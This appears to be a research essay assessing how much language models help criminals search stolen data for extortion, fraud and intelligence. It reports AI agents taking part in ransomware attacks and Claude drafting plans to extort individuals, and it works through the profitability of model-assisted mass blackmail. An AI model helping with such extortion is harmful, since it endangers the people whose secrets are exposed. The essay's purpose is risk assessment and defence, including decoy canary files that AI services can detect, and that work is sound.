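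AI is speeding up other stages of an attack too. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* describes a ransomware attack carried out partly by a person and partly by an AI agent. SOCRadar's *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware* (2026) reports that partners of two gangs were using AI to break into networks. According to Ahmed's *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* (2026), the seven servers SOCRadar found held 8,257 AI messages.

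Experts disagree about how much AI has helped attackers. Irina Mezheneva, an engineer at the Russian company Gazinformservice, told Samusenko that breaking in and keeping access remain difficult, and that AI helps more with phishing emails, coding and sorting stolen data. But most of the 16 companies Reuters surveyed saw a sharp rise in breaches in October 2026, which experts blamed on freely available AI agents. Two saw no increase over the previous year, and a third, Rapid7, said the number of severe incidents was steady.

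If the other stages get faster, sifting will take up a larger share of the work. Suppose an extortion takes 100 hours, 20 of them spent sifting, and AI cuts the other 80 hours to 20. Sifting is now half of the remaining 40 hours, so a 62-fold speed-up in sifting would make the whole crime almost twice as fast. The same test result would therefore be more worrying than when the other stages were slow.

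### Do victims pay to keep data private?

Searching stolen data faster earns an extortionist nothing unless victims pay. Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to extortion, publishes payment rates from its own cases. Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) reports that 15% of victims paid in the second quarter of 2026 when the thief had stolen data but not encrypted it. Veeam, which owns Coveware, calls this a record low. The rate was probably higher a year earlier, since TechRadar's *The end of ransomware?* gives 19% for the third quarter of 2025. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports a slight rise in the third quarter of 2026 but says rates remain near historic lows.

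The fall is steeper for CL0P, a gang that has repeatedly stolen data from many organisations at once through flaws in software they all used. Coveware's *Why zero day downstream mass data extortion campaigns are losing their bite* (2026) estimates that close to 25% of victims paid in its first such campaign. Veeam gives the rates for three later campaigns.

| Extortion using only stolen data | Share of victims who paid |
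|---|---:|
| CL0P, Accellion, 2021 | close to 25% |
| CL0P, GoAnywhere, 2023 | close to 20% |
| CL0P, MOVEit, 2023 | about 2.5% |
| CL0P, Cleo, 2024 | 0% |
| Coveware's cases, third quarter of 2025 | 19% |
| Coveware's cases, second quarter of 2026 | 15% |

The CL0P rates are estimates for everyone affected by a campaign, whereas the rates from Coveware's cases cover only victims who sought its help, so the two are not comparable. Veeam says that Coveware's cases are not a representative sample. A company that ignores a demand may never call for help, so the true rate could be lower than the rate in these cases.

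Payment rates fell over a period in which language models became much better at reading documents. This is only weak evidence that sifting with a model does not help extortionists, since few gangs may have been doing it. Coveware attributes the fall mainly to victims being unable to check whether a thief has deleted their data. When police took down the LockBit gang in 2024, they found that it had kept the data of victims who had paid. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) describes a more recent case, in which someone reportedly paid to have data from the software company Klue deleted, and a second criminal group then turned out to have samples of it. Using a model to find a more damaging file can make victims more afraid to refuse payment, but it can't make a thief's promise to delete the file more believable.

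Some victims still pay a great deal to keep their files private. The average payment in Coveware's cases rose to $1.9 million in the second quarter of 2026, although the median fell to $150,000. Coveware attributes the high average mainly to a few very large payments, many of them to the Silent Ransom Group, which steals confidential files from law firms. *Silent Ransom Group Allegedly Extorted $207 Million Without Encrypting Files* (Paganini, 2026) reports an allegation that the group took $207 million from 27 law firms in six months, an average of about $7.7 million each.

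These payments show that the content of stolen files can matter a lot. But the group did not need a language model to choose law firms as victims, and because their files are mostly confidential, that choice removed much of the need to sift through them. A model would be more useful to a gang that stole a furniture maker's files, where the few damaging documents are harder to find.

If a model helps a gang find more damaging files, even a small rise in the share of victims who pay could be worth more to the gang than the hours the model saves. Suppose a gang demands $150,000 from each victim and 15% pay. If the files raise that share to 18%, the gang earns an average of $4,500 more per victim, while saving 50 hours of sifting at $40 an hour is worth only $2,000. A test of document search can't measure the effect on payment. Testers could get some idea of it by having executives play the victim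 and decide whether to pay after seeing files found either with or without the model. People may behave differently when the money is real, but the exercise would at least show whether the files found with the model are more alarming.

### One good file, or none

Even a model with low recall could help an extortionist, who needs only a few damaging files. But a poor keyword search may also find a few, which makes the model less necessary. The model's advantage would then be in recognising which of those files would hurt the victim most, which recall doesn't measure. This would help most if the thief knows little about the victim's business.

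Some extortionists don't need to read stolen files to demand a ransom. The Gentlemen, an extortion gang, gave Nvidia a deadline for paying a ransom in November 2026. With 235 hours left, the gang had shown no proof of a breach, according to *Nvidia ransom demand* (Naprys, 2026). If a gang is bluffing, a model that reads stolen files gives it no uplift, although one that writes convincing threats might.

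Bluffing works less well on victims who ask for proof, so as more victims do, attackers benefit more from finding a real and damaging file quickly. Veeam advises companies to check samples and test the attacker's claims, particularly when the attacker is a lone criminal or a very small group. Such attackers accounted for 17% of Coveware's cases in the second quarter of 2026, and Veeam says they may exaggerate what they hold or misunderstand its value. They could therefore gain more from a model than an established gang would.

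### Crimes that become worth committing

The five-stage calculation assumes that the extortion would have happened without language models. Carlini and colleagues argue that language models will mainly make new crimes profitable. If they are right, the misuse risk could be large even if the speed-up for existing gangs is small.

They use a simple model of a criminal's profit:

value of an attack = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of developing the attack

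Criminals can earn more by getting more money from each victim or by attacking more victims. An attack on one bank may justify months of work, while criminals who attack a million home computers have to treat every victim alike. Ransomware suits the second approach because almost everyone wants their files back. A language model could make it cheap enough to study every victim closely and find the secret each would pay most to protect.

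An invented example shows how much the cost of reading matters. Suppose a criminal has 10,000 stolen mailboxes, and 200 of them contain a secret that the owner might pay to protect. If reading one mailbox by hand takes ten hours, reading them all costs $4 million in labour at $40 an hour. A cheap model could read them all for about $6,700, based on Carlini and colleagues' upper estimate for searching Enron's email. Suppose the model finds 100 of the secrets and wrongly flags another 100 mailboxes. Checking the 200 flagged mailboxes takes 50 hours, and contacting the 100 owners whose secrets were found takes another 100.

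| | Reading by hand | Cheap model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reading the mailboxes | $4,000,000 | $6,700 |
| Checking what the model flagged | – | $2,000 |
| Contacting victims | $8,000 | $4,000 |
| Income if 10% of those contacted pay $2,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| Profit or loss | −$3,968,000 | +$7,300 |

With 50% recall and 50% precision, the model would look mediocre in a document-review test, but it turns a hopeless crime into a slightly profitable one. A more accurate model isn't necessarily more profitable for the criminal if it costs more. In 2025, only an expensive model could reliably find the affair in Enron's email, and searching 10,000 mailboxes with it would have cost about $200,000 or more.

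The argument is strongest for data that somebody has already stolen. The break-in and the copying are finished, so sifting makes up most of the remaining work. The bottom row of the earlier table fits these cases better than the row for 20%. For instance, anybody can download the Berlin files, and a criminal then only has to find something useful and exploit it. A gang could also go back to old data from companies that refused to pay and look for individuals to blackmail.

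There is less evidence that criminals are doing this. Claude's profit plans included extorting individuals, but Anthropic does not say that the criminal carried out that part. *Ransomware Gangs Threaten Employees' Families as AI-Powered Attacks Escalate* (Divya, 2026) cites a report by the security company Semperis that gangs now threaten the families of their victims' employees. These threats make extortion more personal, but they can be a way to pressure the company, and gangs can make them without reading many private files.

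The most uncertain number in the example is the share of victims who pay, assumed to be 10%. If only 6% did, the criminal would lose money. Companies have learned not to trust a promise to delete data, but a frightened person with no adviser might be easier to convince. But an ordinary person may also have little money, go to the police, or not know how to pay in cryptocurrency. Contacting victims also takes time, unless the criminal automates that too. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that some of their attacks were still too expensive to use widely.

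The main point of their argument still seems right. It requires only a model that reads cheaply and is right often enough, even if it doesn't outperform expert reviewers. Tests should therefore report the cost of searching each person's data and how many real secrets that search finds, as well as the speed-up over a skilled searcher. The harm could also exceed the criminal's profit, because people who refuse to pay may have their secrets published.

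### What defenders can do with the same tools

Language models can also help a company find out whose information a thief has taken. The company starts with an advantage over the thief because it knows its own files.

A model may help the company more than it helps an extortionist, because the company must find nearly everyone affected, while an extortionist needs only a few valuable files. In the earlier comparison, the model was slower than CAL at finding the first few valuable files but faster at reaching 90% recall, which is closer to what the company needs. A tester could use the same data to report the speed-up for both the extortionist and the company.

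Speed helps the company because it has to make decisions while the gang is making threats. Snape says that one of the most significant mistakes companies make is notifying people before knowing whose data was affected. A quick search of the company's own files can show whether the gang's account is realistic. The gang's analysis can also help, since one of the Kennedys lawyers said that any folders it mentions show investigators where to look. However, searching only the files that the gang publishes would be a mistake. Ransom-ISAC's *Ransomware leak collection analysis* warns that leaks are almost always incomplete, so a file that is missing from the leak may still have been stolen.

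Companies can also keep less data. This helps whether or not the thief has a language model, but only if the company deletes files that are valuable to a thief. For example, a company might have 500 valuable files among 100,000. If it deletes 250 valuable files that it no longer needs, a thief with 80% recall finds 200 instead of 400. If it instead deletes 50,000 worthless files, the richness doubles from 0.5% to 1%, which makes the thief's search easier.

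A third defence is to plant decoy files that an AI company can recognise. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (Raz, Putrevu and colleagues, 2026) describes how to hide a code in the text of a real file or a generated fake one. When someone uploads the file to an AI service, the service checks for the code and can block the request before the model reads the file.

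In tests, the code always survived ordinary handling and clean-up of the text. With the best method for fake files, it also survived 97% of the time when someone deliberately altered the text to remove it. A poor combination of hiding methods reduced that rate to zero. Checking the codes cryptographically produced no false alarms, and the system stopped a simulated AI-run ransomware attack before it encrypted any files.

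If a thief uploads a random 2% of the stolen files, the chance that the upload includes at least one decoy is 87% with 100 decoys (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), but only 18% with ten. Decoys that look valuable should raise that chance, because a thief is more likely to choose them.

The main weakness is that the check works only with AI services that agree to look for decoys. A gang that runs a model on its own computers, as TITAN says it does, would avoid it. Decoys might still waste the gang's time. If a collection contains 500 valuable files and 500 convincing decoys, about half of the files that look valuable will be worthless. But companies have to keep track of their decoys, or the decoys could waste their own investigators' time too.

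### Which test results should change our level of concern

A measured speed-up means different things for the three kinds of thief, so testers should decide before the test which results would matter for each.

| Aim | Results that should raise concern | Results that should lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Extortion | Outsiders with a model find and recognise damaging files much sooner than outsiders with keyword search. Searching one person's data costs less than the likely income from it. | Keyword searchers find equally damaging files just as quickly. False leads take more time to check than the real finds are worth. |
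| Fraud | The model finds many more usable records per dollar than well-configured pattern search and a trained classifier, including in scans and several languages. | The lead disappears against those baselines, or the extra records sell for less than they cost to find and check. |
| Intelligence | The model repeatedly finds single planted items that skilled searchers miss, in private collections it could not have seen in training. | Average recall is high, but the model misses items with unusual wording or needs criteria that an outsider could not write. |

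The Redgrave result should barely change our level of concern about extortion. It measures how well a model finds nearly all the relevant documents in a lawsuit, and the reviewers it beat were not trying to find the most damaging file first. We would learn much more from a trial in which outsiders search an unfamiliar company's files. Even a large speed-up in that trial would matter less for gangs that can't keep up with their negotiations than for lone criminals. A low cost per person would be worrying even without a speed-up, because it could make new crimes profitable.

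The evidence about fraud is more direct. The searches of Enron's email and the Kennedy files already justify some concern, although better pattern rules or a small trained classifier might remove much of the language models' advantage. If many fraudsters find more stolen records, each record may sell for less, so finding twice as many need not double the money or harm.

Carlini and colleagues expected little uplift for governments, which they said already had all the resources they needed for sophisticated attacks. This argument seems less convincing for searching stolen data than for breaking in. An intelligence service may have excellent hackers and still steal more than its analysts can read, and the suspected Russian group in Anthropic's 2026 account used AI to organise hundreds of gigabytes of data. The important measure is the chance of finding a rare item in time. If skilled searchers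 find a planted item within a week in 20% of trials without a model and 60% with one, that should cause serious concern, even if the model's average recall on ordinary documents is no better than CAL's.
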